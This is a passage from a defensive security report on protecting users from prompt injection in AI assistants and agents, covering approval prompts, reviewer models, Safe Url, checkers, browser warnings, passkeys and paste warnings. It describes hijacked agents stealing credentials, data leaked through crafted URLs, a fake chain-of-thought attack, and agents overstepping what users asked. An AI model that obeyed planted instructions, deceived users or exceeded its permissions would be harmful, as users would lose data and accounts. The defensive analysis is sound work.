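Rules set in advance could also reduce the number of decisions, but in Yan's experiment people mostly put the decisions off by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when the agent asked, and the other 15 had run automatically. Even for private information, where "never" would not have blocked anything the tasks required, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and ten chose "never".

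It is unclear why this group approved more requests than the others. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this. Yan also added people to this group after the random assignment, although the result was similar without them. The finding doesn't count against firm rules, since a "never" rule blocked every action it covered. But people are reluctant to commit to such a rule before they know which cases will come up.

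### Showing effects and allowing undo

Approval prompts could show what an action does instead of the command that does it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without close review. This may be because careful people do both, but a list of changes still gives the user something concrete to check.

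Describing effects reliably is difficult. Yan built software that used a model to sort tools into categories, such as spending or deleting, based on their names and descriptions. In a simulation, a user's "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Yan tested only ordinary descriptions, not deceptive ones, and concluded that the software was not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

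Zhong and colleagues' system, YoloFS, lets a command run but holds back its changes to files, so no one has to predict the command's effects. The user reviews the changes at the end and decides whether to keep them. The agent can also inspect and undo its own changes. Agents corrected the damage in eight of the 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

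A hijacked agent would have no reason to correct the damage, so the user's final review would matter more than these results suggest. But YoloFS doesn't let the agent make its changes permanent, which gives the user some protection even if the agent is hostile. Undo can't take back a payment or an email. It also can't help once someone has read a secret, so YoloFS still asks the user before an agent opens sensitive files.

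### Letting another model decide

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewing model that can replace the user for most approvals. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. A hijacked agent's explanations therefore can't influence the reviewer, whereas a person asked to approve an action has often just read the agent's reasons for it.

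In an early test, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far in trying to help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic wrote that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

However, people are often not careful. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only six that a tester had refused.

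Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different skills or done different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, and another model judged the harm.

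Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection attacks, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with no safeguards, so it is hard to tell from this test how much the automatic reviewer helped. Automatic review made a clearer difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with review. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

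Automated review still leaves some decisions to the user. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The user, who may have had little recent practice reviewing actions, then has to approve or reject them just after the agent has repeatedly tried to do something the reviewer classified as dangerous.

### Acts that never produce a prompt

Like the technical controls described earlier, approval prompts cover only what the agent does through its own software. If a hijacked agent tells the user to run a command, sign in to a fake login page or phone a number, it has only produced text, so no prompt appears. The browser or operating system may still show its own warning.

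Refusing a request doesn't necessarily protect the user, because the agent can put the same command in its answer for the user to run. For example, Claude Code's reviewer should never approve sending secrets to an outside destination, but Anthropic notes that users can still run such a command themselves.

Some careful users already take over risky steps. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one user who preferred to delete files personally and another who would probably change system settings by hand rather than let the agent do it. This is sensible if users work out the step themselves, but if they copy the agent's command, they move a dangerous action out of the sandbox and away from any reviewer.

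An attacker can also trick the user into giving the agent a harmful instruction. In a security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to steal login credentials. The employee gave it to Claude Code. The researchers repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of those runs. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences rely on the user's intent, and here the instruction had come from the user. A hijacked assistant could suggest a prompt for its user to paste into another agent, which would treat it as the user's own request.

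## What can be checked or removed before the assistant's answer is shown?

An answer that tells the user to run a command produces no approval prompt, but it still passes through the developer's software before it reaches the screen. The developer can train the model not to write such an answer, change how links and images appear, or have other software check the text first. These defences have the advantage of not relying on the user to notice the attack, which few people did in the experiments.

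### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

OpenAI bases part of its training on its Instruction Hierarchy research, which aims to teach models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones. A model that recognises a planted instruction can ignore it or tell the user about it. Telling the user is more helpful, because they can then distrust the rest of the page too.

Developers can also remind the model of the user's task while it works. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes software that surrounds outside text with instructions telling Gemini to stick to that task and ignore anything in the text that conflicts with it.

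Training needs a supply of new attacks, and people find them slowly. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. The attacking model succeeded in 84% of test scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. A low success rate can therefore reflect weak testers rather than a secure model. According to The Hacker News (2026), an early version of GPT-Red also found an attack that uses a fake chain of thought, which is text that looks like the target model's own reasoning. This attack worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

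Published results for 2026 vary greatly, partly because testers give the attacker different numbers of attempts. The table shows this number, the attack budget, where it was reported with the result.

| Model | Reported | What the model was doing | Attack budget | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Constrained coding, no extra safeguards | 200 attempts | 0% |
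| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Operating a graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Operating a graphical interface | 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | Coding, against an attacker who adapts | 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Coding, against an attacker who adapts | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
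| GPT-5.6 | August | Using tools and outside content | – | 2.94% to 3.77% on average |
| GPT-6 Sol | October | Handling indirect injections | – | 2.87% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from Digital Applied (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers GPT-5.6, and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) covers GPT-6 Sol.

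Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting and most often gave way in another, so a single number is a poor measure of a model's resistance. On the graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed, so the lower rate suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

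How hard Fable 5 was to hijack depends on what the 0.41% measures. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, the model was very hard to hijack. If it is the share of single attempts that succeeded, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time (1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰).

OpenAI's two models were much more vulnerable to indirect injections than to attacks typed into the chat, which succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 and 0.01% against GPT-6 Sol. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it placed known attacks in the material that tools returned to the model. If the later tests worked the same way, a rate of about 3% applies only to known attacks, and a new one could succeed more often.

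People also disagree about whether models are improving. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, had achieved the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, concludes that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections and that Anthropic had reported this too quietly. Both could be right, because Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 did better than one earlier model but worse than another on coding and computer-use tests.

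Most of these tests involve agents that write code or operate a computer. They are weaker evidence about an assistant that only talks, because a model that has learned not to send files to strangers could still repeat a false account warning in a summary.

### Rules against deceiving the user

Companies also publish rules for how their models should treat people. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should treat instructions inside a document or a tool's output as information, with no authority of their own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes the same rule for instructions in content such as an email a user shares. Under the constitution, a business building on Claude may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. Claude also should not manipulate users with tactics such as false urgency, or deceive them in ways that harm them.

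Rules about honesty could help when rules about authority fail, such as when a model mistakes a planted instruction for a real one from the developer. The model should still refuse to frighten the user with an invented security alert, because nobody is entitled to ask for that.

However, a model can only refuse to lie if it knows that a statement is false. In the repair example, the attacker can write in the forum post that a certain command completes the repair, without telling the assistant to deceive anyone. The assistant may then repeat the claim in good faith without breaking any rule about honesty, although it might be careless about its sources.

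Models don't always follow the rules, either. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often followed some developers' instructions to assert things it knew to be false. This pressure came from developers, but a model that gives in to it may also give in to pressure from a web page.

### How Safe Url works

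If the model obeys a planted instruction, the next chance to intervene is when it produces a web address. OpenAI's Safe Url, which the company describes in two posts and a technical paper, tries to detect whether an address would send information from the conversation to someone else.

Suppose a user has shared a medical letter with ChatGPT, and showing the hijacked answer would load an address on the attacker's site that ends with the diagnosis.

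1. Before ChatGPT loads the address, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
2. The attacker's home page might be there, but the version with the diagnosis should not be, because it didn't exist until the model wrote it.
3. The software then blocks the request and tells the model to find another way to do the task, or it asks the user.
4. If it asks, a dialog titled "Check this link is safe" shows the address and warns that it may share information from the conversation. The user can copy the link or open it.

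OpenAI applies the same mechanism to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, to searches in deep research, and to some of the links that users click. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives an innocent example: someone asks where to buy a car, and ChatGPT offers a link to a search for cars in London. Clicking the link tells the car site where the user lives, which the user probably wants. The URL alone doesn't show whether the user would mind, so ChatGPT sometimes has to ask. If a website's owner has asked OpenAI not to catalogue the site, ChatGPT asks about every link to it.

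An attacker can still leak data a little at a time. The researcher behind Embrace The Red pointed out in 2023 that a site with a separate public page for each letter and digit could receive a secret through the order in which those pages are visited. Every address would be in the crawler's records and contain no private data, but the sequence would spell out the secret. OpenAI's paper acknowledges this. The researcher suggests refusing to load the same address twice in a session, which would make it hard to spell a word with repeated letters.

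The check also has to be in place in every app that shows the assistant's replies. OpenAI introduced an early version in December 2023, but the researcher found ways around it, and the company's apps for Macs and iPhones didn't have it at first. PromptArmor found that when people use an agent through a messaging app such as Telegram or Slack, the app may fetch a preview of any link in the agent's reply. Fetching the preview sends the same request as a click, so the data can leave as soon as the reply arrives. The agent's developer may have no control over this, even if it handles links correctly in its own window.

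Anthropic uses a stricter rule for the tool that opens web pages in Claude. As Willison (2026) explains, Claude could open an exact address only if the user had typed it or Claude's search tool had returned it, so it could not add private data to an address and visit it. The rule made an exception for links on pages Claude had already opened, and a researcher, Ayush Paul, used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Willison reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem, had removed the exception.

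These rules are attractive because they don't depend on recognising an attack. But they don't stop the user from visiting a fake login page, and the dialog in Safe Url leaves the final decision to the user. A hijacked assistant could also tell the user in advance to expect a routine warning and choose to open the link.

### Images, links and copy buttons

Developers can also change what the user sees. Google does not display images from outside addresses in Gemini's answers. It checks links against Safe Browsing, its list of dangerous sites, and replaces any that match with the words "suspicious link removed". The rest of the answer stays, so a mistake removes only one link. When the security company Tenable tested Gemini, it also saw links redirected through a Google address and suspicious answers cut short.

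If a link goes through a redirect, the developer can add a confirmation page. In 2024, Embrace The Red described such a page in Google's Colab, a tool for writing and running code, that showed the destination before the user went there. Showing the full address helps when a link's visible text hides where it leads, but it helps less when the address is genuine. In the same tests, a hijacked Gemini could invite the user to a Google Meet call with a scammer, and the meeting's address would belong to Google.

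| Change to the display | What it makes harder | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out images from other sites | Automatic leaks and QR codes loaded from an attacker's server | Links and text |
| Remove links to known dangerous sites | Visits to phishing pages already on the list | New phishing pages |
| Make links unclickable | Clicking by habit | Copying the address by hand |
| Show the full destination | Hiding an address behind friendly words | Lookalike addresses and misuse of genuine sites |
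| Leave the copy button off commands | Pasting a command without reading it | Selecting the text or retyping it |
| Reserve the look of an alert for real alerts | Imitating a system warning | The same warning in an ordinary sentence |

None of these changes affects plain-text instructions, such as "Call this number about your account" or a request to type a login code into the chat.

The case for removing the copy button is particularly uncertain. ClickFix pages put the command on the clipboard for the victim, presumably because each extra step loses some people. Removing the button might therefore lose the attacker a few victims, but it would also annoy many programmers, who use it constantly. A developer could instead remove it only when the command came from an outside page.

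Keeping assistant text visually separate from real alerts seems to take less work. In the ChatGPhish tests, an attacker's notice appeared in the assistant's formatting. When Google blocks a response, it shows a yellow banner outside the answer, in a part of the window controlled by the software. An attacker who hijacks the assistant can't put a fake alert there if the model can't write to that area. But users have to know that real alerts appear only there, and someone who has never seen one may accept an imitation in the text.

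The software must also finish checking the answer and removing unsafe parts before the browser acts on it. Assistants usually display an answer word by word while the model is still writing. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* traces a 2026 flaw called SearchLeak to this kind of display, because the browser could act on part of an answer before the software had finished. Holding back the whole answer would avoid the problem but make the assistant feel slower. A developer could compromise by showing ordinary text immediately and holding back only links, images and commands.

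### Labels showing where text came from

Permiso criticised ChatGPT for showing links from a web page without identifying the page as their source. A provenance label would identify it. In the insurance example, the request to confirm an account might be labelled with the name of the site it came from, so the user could see that it was not the assistant's own advice.

The software has to write the label, because a hijacked model could credit its text to anyone. Information-flow control provides such labels, but they apply to the whole answer, so the correct summary and the false warning would get the same label. Users would see it on nearly every answer based on the web and would probably stop looking at it.

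A link's source is easier to label precisely than a sentence's, because the software can search for the address in what the user typed, the search results and the pages the model read. If the address appears only in a stranger's email, the software can label it as coming from there. If it appears nowhere, the model either composed it or got it from training, and the software can treat it as more suspect. The same comparison works for phone numbers and, less reliably, for commands, which a model often rewrites to suit the user's computer.

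It is harder to predict how people would respond to the label. The closest evidence is Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, in which a "Sponsored" label and a warning helped people identify the promoted books but hardly changed what they chose. A label reading "From an email by an unknown sender" might work better because it sounds more worrying. Labels would not help against text from a hacked website or a colleague's hijacked account, because they would name a source the user trusts.

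### A second model that reads the material or the answer

OpenAI uses automated monitors, which are AI models, to identify and block injections. It can update them faster than it can retrain the main model. Google has classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files. If only some of the material contains such instructions, Gemini answers from the rest. If all of it does, the user gets a notice with a link to a help page instead of an answer. Google hopes these notices will teach people to recognise similar attacks.

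These classifiers mostly examine the model's input. OpenAI's warning that well-developed attacks usually get past such filters applies to them, and some people at Google seem to agree. *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google*, notes on a 2026 talk by one of the company's security engineers, lists the failures of fixed filters and trained classifiers, and calls using a language model as a judge a "recursive trap". The judge also reads text that the attacker wrote, so the attacker can try to hijack the judge too.

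Checking the answer is a somewhat easier problem. A planted instruction can take almost any form, but a user-mediated attack has to end with a request to the user, and there are only so many kinds. A second model could look for:

- a request for a password, a login code or a recovery phrase
- a command that downloads and runs something, or turns off a protection
- a link, phone number or payment detail that has nothing to do with the user's question

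The developer can make the second model harder to hijack by showing it the user's request and the proposed answer but not the untrusted page. In the insurance example, it would see a request to summarise a policy and an answer that ends by telling the user to confirm an account, but not the hidden text that gave the assistant a reason to say so. Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code similarly reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the documents.

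The separation is incomplete because the answer is made from the untrusted page, so a hijacked assistant could include a sentence meant to influence the checker. The user might see that sentence too, which should deter some attackers. A checker that can't see the page also lacks useful information. If the insurance company really does require customers to confirm their accounts this week, the checker may remove the most important line of the summary.

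In these posts, neither Google nor OpenAI gives detection or false-alarm rates for its checks. The closest figures are for Anthropic's reviewer, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers and, in an earlier test, 0.4% of ordinary actions. But that reviewer judged actions, such as deleting a folder, which have clearer effects than answers do. Advice to visit a page, for example, may be harmless or disastrous depending on who runs the page.

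Attackers who adapt would lower the detection rate. If a checker catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has about an even chance of getting through at least once in 14 tries. An attacker with an ordinary account can practise on the same product in private and then use only the attack that worked. The developer may notice the failed attempts and update the checker, and OpenAI's fast updates would help with this.

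### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good checker produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. For example, if one answer in 100,000 is hijacked, and the checker catches 95% of hijacked answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones, about 99% of its alarms will be false. The one-in-100,000 rate is an assumption, because nobody has measured the true share of hijacked answers.

Among ten million answers, 100 would be hijacked. The checker would catch 95 of them and miss five. It would also flag about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 honest answers. That is about 105 false alarms for each true one, so an alarm would be right less than 1% of the time. In general:

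false alarms per true alarm = *f* × (1 − *p*) / (*d* × *p*)

Here *p* is the share of answers that are hijacked, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Better detection hardly changes the result, since a checker that caught every attack would still raise 100 false alarms for each true one. To reach one false alarm per true alarm, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one honest answer in 105,000. At the detection and false-alarm rates of Anthropic's reviewer, a checker would raise about 450 false alarms for each true one.

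A warning on every flagged answer would therefore be wrong about 99% of the time, and users would learn to dismiss it even when it was right. Asking the user to confirm has the same problem and adds a click.

Blocking avoids that, but about 105 people would lose a legitimate answer for each person the checker protected. This may be acceptable if each person loses little. Removing one link takes less away from the user than removing the whole answer, and a user who still wants the page can search for it.

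The software could respond to an alarm in ways the user would barely notice. It could have the model write the answer again without the page that caused the alarm, much as Safe Url tells the agent to try another way. Or it could send flagged answers to a slower, more capable checker, which would have to read only about one answer in a thousand. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a comparable approach to a different risk, in which safeguards against misuse, such as cyberattacks, pass certain requests to a less capable model. Anthropic set these safeguards cautiously enough to catch some harmless requests, and on average they trigger in less than 5% of sessions. Users have much less reason to complain about these false alarms than about refusals, because they still get an answer, even if it is slightly weaker.

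### When honest help looks like an attack

A checker that rejected every link and command would make the assistant useless for the tasks where people most need help. Someone resetting a bank password needs a link to a login page. Someone whose program won't open may need a command, and many legitimate programs are installed with a command that downloads and runs a script.

This also limits what the developer gains by checking fewer answers. Suppose only one answer in 20 draws on outside text and also contains a link, a command or a login step, and all the hijacked answers are in that group. If the checker read only those answers, the illustrative rates would give about five false alarms for each true one. But honest answers in this group look much more like attacks than a recipe does. If their false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, there would be about 53 false alarms for each true one,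 roughly half as many as from checking every answer at 0.1%.

An assistant rarely needs the user to type a password, a one-time code or a wallet's recovery phrase into the chat, so the software could block such requests with few complaints. It could also compare a login link with the organisation's known address. For the bank customer, it could replace the model's link with a link to the bank's home page, which would serve an honest user almost as well.

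Commands are harder to check because a command's purpose depends on what it downloads. The software could look up whether the command appears in the program's official instructions, but many correct repairs don't appear there, especially those for unusual faults.

Relevance to the task is the least reliable clue. It works on the insurance summary but fails on the repair, where a checker that sees only the user's request and the answer would find that the answer fits the request.

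## What can still stop the harm when the user is about to act?

If a checker lets the repair command through, the assistant's own software can do nothing more to stop it. But the user still has to paste the command into another program, which can warn them or refuse to run it. Similarly, a browser can block a dangerous link, and a login service can turn away an attacker who has the right password. The attacker's text has not hijacked these programs, and they have information that the assistant's software lacks, such as the real address of the page asking for a password.

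Some of these defences work whatever the user believes. Others only give the user one more chance to stop.

### Warnings before a dangerous page

Before opening a link, most browsers compare its address with a list of known dangerous sites. Chrome and Firefox use Google's Safe Browsing list, which Gemini also uses, while Edge uses Microsoft's SmartScreen. If the address matches, the browser shows a full-page warning, and the user can usually turn back or continue.

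*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested security experts' long-held assumption that people ignore browser security warnings. It used records of 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to real users in May and June 2013.

| Type of warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

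Most people turned back when their browser warned them about a malware or phishing page. Certificate warnings were much less effective, probably because they are often false alarms caused by a badly configured website. Chrome also repeated the warning each time someone returned to such a site, while Firefox could remember that the user had accepted it. Extra clicks didn't seem to deter people. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning, and 84% of those who made the first two also made the third.

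These numbers are now out of date. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) says that better designs had persuaded more people to turn back, although earlier research suggested that many still didn't understand the warnings.

Warnings work much better when they interrupt the user. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment in which Egelman and colleagues sent fake shopping emails to 60 people. The emails fooled 90% of those who saw a warning that didn't interrupt them. They fooled 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning and nobody who saw Firefox's. According to *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020), all major browsers now use warnings that interrupt.

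People might heed a warning less when a trusted assistant has sent them to the page. Akhawe and Felt suggest that trust in a site could similarly explain why Chrome's malware warnings stopped a smaller share of users than Firefox's. Chrome also showed its warnings when a well-known site had loaded an advertisement from a dangerous address, and users who trusted the site may not have believed them. Technical skill didn't reliably help. Among people who used Chrome's daily test version, which is meant for advanced users, 54.8% continued past malware warnings.

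A list of known phishing pages can't include one that went up an hour ago. Checking the address by eye doesn't always work either. In a June 2025 campaign that Microsoft describes, the button in a message posing as one from the US Social Security Administration led first to a Google advertising address and then to the attacker's site. Anyone who followed the usual advice to hover over the link would have seen Google's address.

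Some employers instead use isolated browsing, which opens the page on a remote computer and sends the user only a picture of it. Malicious code on the page can't reach the user's machine, even if the user is fooled. But opening a link still sends the site any private data the link contains, and the user can still type a password into the page. An employer can make unfamiliar sites read-only, which stops the user from entering passwords there but also from filling in legitimate forms.

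### How repetition weakens a warning

People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation. In a 2015 brain-imaging experiment, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*).

Vance et al. (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured how this affects behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students used an app store built for the study on their own phones. Each weekday, they installed and ranked three of ten unfamiliar apps. Before each installation, a notice listed what the app could do. The students were told to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. They had passed a quiz on these four rules and knew they could lose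 their course credit if they broke them too often.

At the start, students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, those who always saw the same notice design rejected 55%, though they saw fewer than five notices a day. Students whose notice kept changing its appearance, sometimes with an animation, still rejected 76%.

This is good evidence because it comes from a randomised experiment on people's own phones. However, the participants were all students, and they needed three apps a day to finish the task, so turning one down took a little extra time. Not every habituation result has held up when repeated. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) reports that Busse and colleagues repeated a different habituation experiment in 2019, this time paying participants, and could not reproduce the original data.

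Changing a warning's appearance each time it appears also makes a hijacked assistant's imitation in the chat more believable, because users can't learn what a real warning looks like.

The simpler remedy is to show fewer warnings. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger, 2016) describes a field experiment that compared six rules for how long a browser should remember that someone had dismissed a certificate warning. The paper argues that repeating a warning the user believes is false makes the browser less trustworthy without making anyone safer. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of risk warnings inside chatbots, similarly recommends keeping warnings for serious concerns, avoiding repeats within a conversation and letting users adjust how often warnings appear. The study provides only weak evidence of how well its own warnings worked, because every participant used the chatbot first without them and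 then with them. People might have behaved differently in the second period anyway, having realised that the researchers were interested in risk.

### Logins that work only on the genuine site

The accountant in the earlier example typed a password and a one-time code into a fake portal, which passed them on to the real login service. Both worked because passwords and codes are valid wherever their owner types them. A passkey is a login method without this weakness.

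1. When the accountant sets up a passkey, their phone or computer creates two linked numbers, called keys. The login service gets the public key. The device keeps the private key and records which site it belongs to.
2. At each login, the service sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser tells the device which site the accountant is really on. The page can't change this, however convincing it looks.
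4. If the device has a key for that site, it asks the accountant for a fingerprint or PIN. It then uses the private key to sign the challenge and the site's address together.
5. The service checks the signature with the public key, and also checks that the signed address is its own.

The attacker's portal can still fetch a challenge from the real service and pass it on, but the browser looks for a key that matches the portal's address, and the login fails because the device has none. If a faulty browser let the device sign anyway, the signed response would contain the wrong address and the real service would reject it. This protection works even if the assistant has completely convinced the accountant to sign in, because the accountant doesn't know the private key and has no code to read out over the phone.

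A security key is a small physical device that works the same way and keeps the private key inside it. It costs money, and its owner needs a spare in case they lose it. Passkeys on a phone are cheaper, but many services don't offer them. People also have to set them up on each service, and moving to a new phone can be awkward.

The main weakness of passkeys is that most services also let users log in another way. If the accountant's firm still accepts a password and a code, the fake portal can display a message that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and prompt for those instead. Even a service that accepts only passkeys needs a way to help users who lose their devices. This is often a recovery code, which a user can read out or paste like a password. Users can give away the recovery phrase for a cryptocurrency wallet in the same way, and no passkey protects it.

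Passkeys also don't protect a computer once the user has run malware on it. After a login, the browser stores a token so the user doesn't have to sign in again on every page, and a password stealer can copy that token along with the user's files. An attacker who gets the user to run a command may therefore not need to get past the login.

Password managers offer weaker protection of the same kind. They save each password with its site's address and offer to fill it in only there. On the fake portal, the accountant would see an empty box where the password normally appears. But they could still copy the password from the manager by hand, and they might not be suspicious, since the box is also empty on genuine sites that have moved their login page to a new address. An assistant could even give an innocent explanation for the empty box. The protection is complete only if the user treats a missing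 password as a reason to stop.

### Keeping secrets out of the chat

An add-on may legitimately need a secret, such as a key to the user's account on another service. If the user types the key into the chat, the model reads it, and a later injection could get the model to repeat it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to other services, restricts how add-ons can ask users for secrets. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) lets an add-on request information through a form inside the assistant's app or, since November 2025, through a separate web page. Add-ons must use the web page, not the form, for passwords, access keys and payment details, so that these go straight to the service without passing through the model or the app.

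The app must also show which add-on made the request, display the full address and get the user's consent before opening the page. It may not fetch the page in advance, which rules out the kind of leak PromptArmor found in link previews. It must open the page in a window that neither the app nor the model can read. The Agent Client Protocol, another standard for agents, has adopted the same division between forms and separate pages.

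These rules protect honest add-ons from accidents well, but do less against dishonest ones. A malicious add-on can ignore them or send the user to an imitation of a trusted site, and the user has to notice that the address is wrong. A hijacked model can also write "paste your key here" in its answer, without using either official method. The rules also let forms ask for a name or an email address, so they wouldn't have protected the journalist in Greshake and colleagues' demonstration.

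The Model Context Protocol describes an attack that works even when the sign-in page is genuine. Alice starts connecting an add-on to an outside account, then tricks Bob into opening the sign-in link and finishing the process. Bob thinks he is connecting his account for his own use, but Alice's session receives the access. A passkey wouldn't help, because Bob is signing in to the right site. The protocol requires the add-on to check that the same person started and finished the process. If the developer implements this check properly, it stops the attack even if Bob notices nothing.

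### Warnings when the user pastes a command

Browsers were among the first programs to warn about pasting. Chrome and Firefox include a console for web developers, and code pasted there can act in whatever account the user has open. Both browsers refuse the first paste until the user types a short phrase to allow it.

Terminals, where people type commands to the computer itself, have been slower to do this. In June 2024, text/plain's *Attack Techniques* noted that Windows Terminal warned about pasted text containing a line break, which can make a command run immediately. The post added that the warning helps only if the user suspects they might be under attack.

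Apple added a more elaborate warning to its own Terminal in macOS 26.4, released on March 24, 2026. MacRumors' *macOS 26.4 Introduces New Security Feature for Terminal Commands* (2026) shows the message, which begins "Possible malware, Paste blocked" and tells the user that the Mac has not been harmed. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* explains that the warning appears when someone who doesn't regularly use Terminal pastes a command from a source such as a website, an email or messaging app, or a "chat agent". The user can still choose "Paste Anyway". If macOS recognises known malware in a command, it shows a separate alert that offers only a way to report a mistake.

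Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher, took the feature apart and found that macOS pauses the paste while Apple's malware protection checks the text, the program it came from and the program it is going to (Wardle, 2026, *No Paste for You!*). Those checks can distinguish a command copied from a browser from one copied from a code editor, but they can't show whether the assistant was hijacked, since its answers come from the same browser window either way. Apple doesn't let other companies' security tools use this mechanism.

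If this warning had existed in December 2025, the Mac user who followed the shared ChatGPT conversation that month would probably have seen it, provided they seldom used Terminal. They might still have pasted the command. Apple gives no figures for how many people choose "Paste Anyway".

Showing the alert only to people who rarely use Terminal fits the research on habituation, because they will seldom see it. 9to5Mac's *Apple support document explains Terminal prompts being blocked by macOS* reports that the alert seemed to appear for regular users as well at first. Exempting regular users spares programmers a lot of annoyance, but it also removes the alert for the people most likely to get commands from an assistant.

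Attackers found a way around the Terminal warning within about two weeks. On April 8, Xhaflaire (2026), in *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS*, described a campaign that had victims run the code in Script Editor, another program that comes with every Mac. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Atomic Stealer MacOS ClickFix Attack Bypasses Apple Security Warnings*, the web page posed as Apple's advice on freeing disk space, and Xhaflaire called the warning "a meaningful friction point" that the attackers had avoided. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) calls this a game of cat and mouse, in which attackers change their method as soon as a defence is in place.

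ClickFix attackers have also switched programs on Windows. They moved from Windows Terminal to the Run box, and in February 2026 a widespread campaign went back to Terminal, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft warns ClickFix attacks targeting Windows Terminal*. A warning in one program can still be worth having, since attackers may lose some victims each time they switch, but nobody has published a measurement of how many.

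### Limiting what a command can do

An employer can also stop the command from running, even if the user trusts it. Microsoft recommends removing the Run box from the computers of people who don't need it, or using a policy that prevents it from starting Windows' built-in tools. Employers can also require scripts to carry a trusted signature. More generally, application control lets a computer run only programs on an approved list.

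These restrictions can be a nuisance, though. They are usually applied through Windows group policies, which Taggart Tech's *ClickFix Fixes Ranked* puts under "Most Cumbersome" in its scoring of such measures for effectiveness and annoyance. It also warns that any real fix will make somebody unhappy. An office worker may never miss the Run box, but a programmer runs new programs all day, and a strict list of allowed programs would make the job nearly impossible. The list also has to include some tools that attackers can misuse, because Windows itself needs them.

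A cheaper option is to give users accounts without administrator rights. A command run from such an account can't take over the whole computer, even if the user types their password when asked. In the Mac case, the script could use the password to get full control only because the account had administrator rights. But limited rights don't protect the documents, browser data and saved logins that a password stealer mostly targets, because the user's own account can read all of them.

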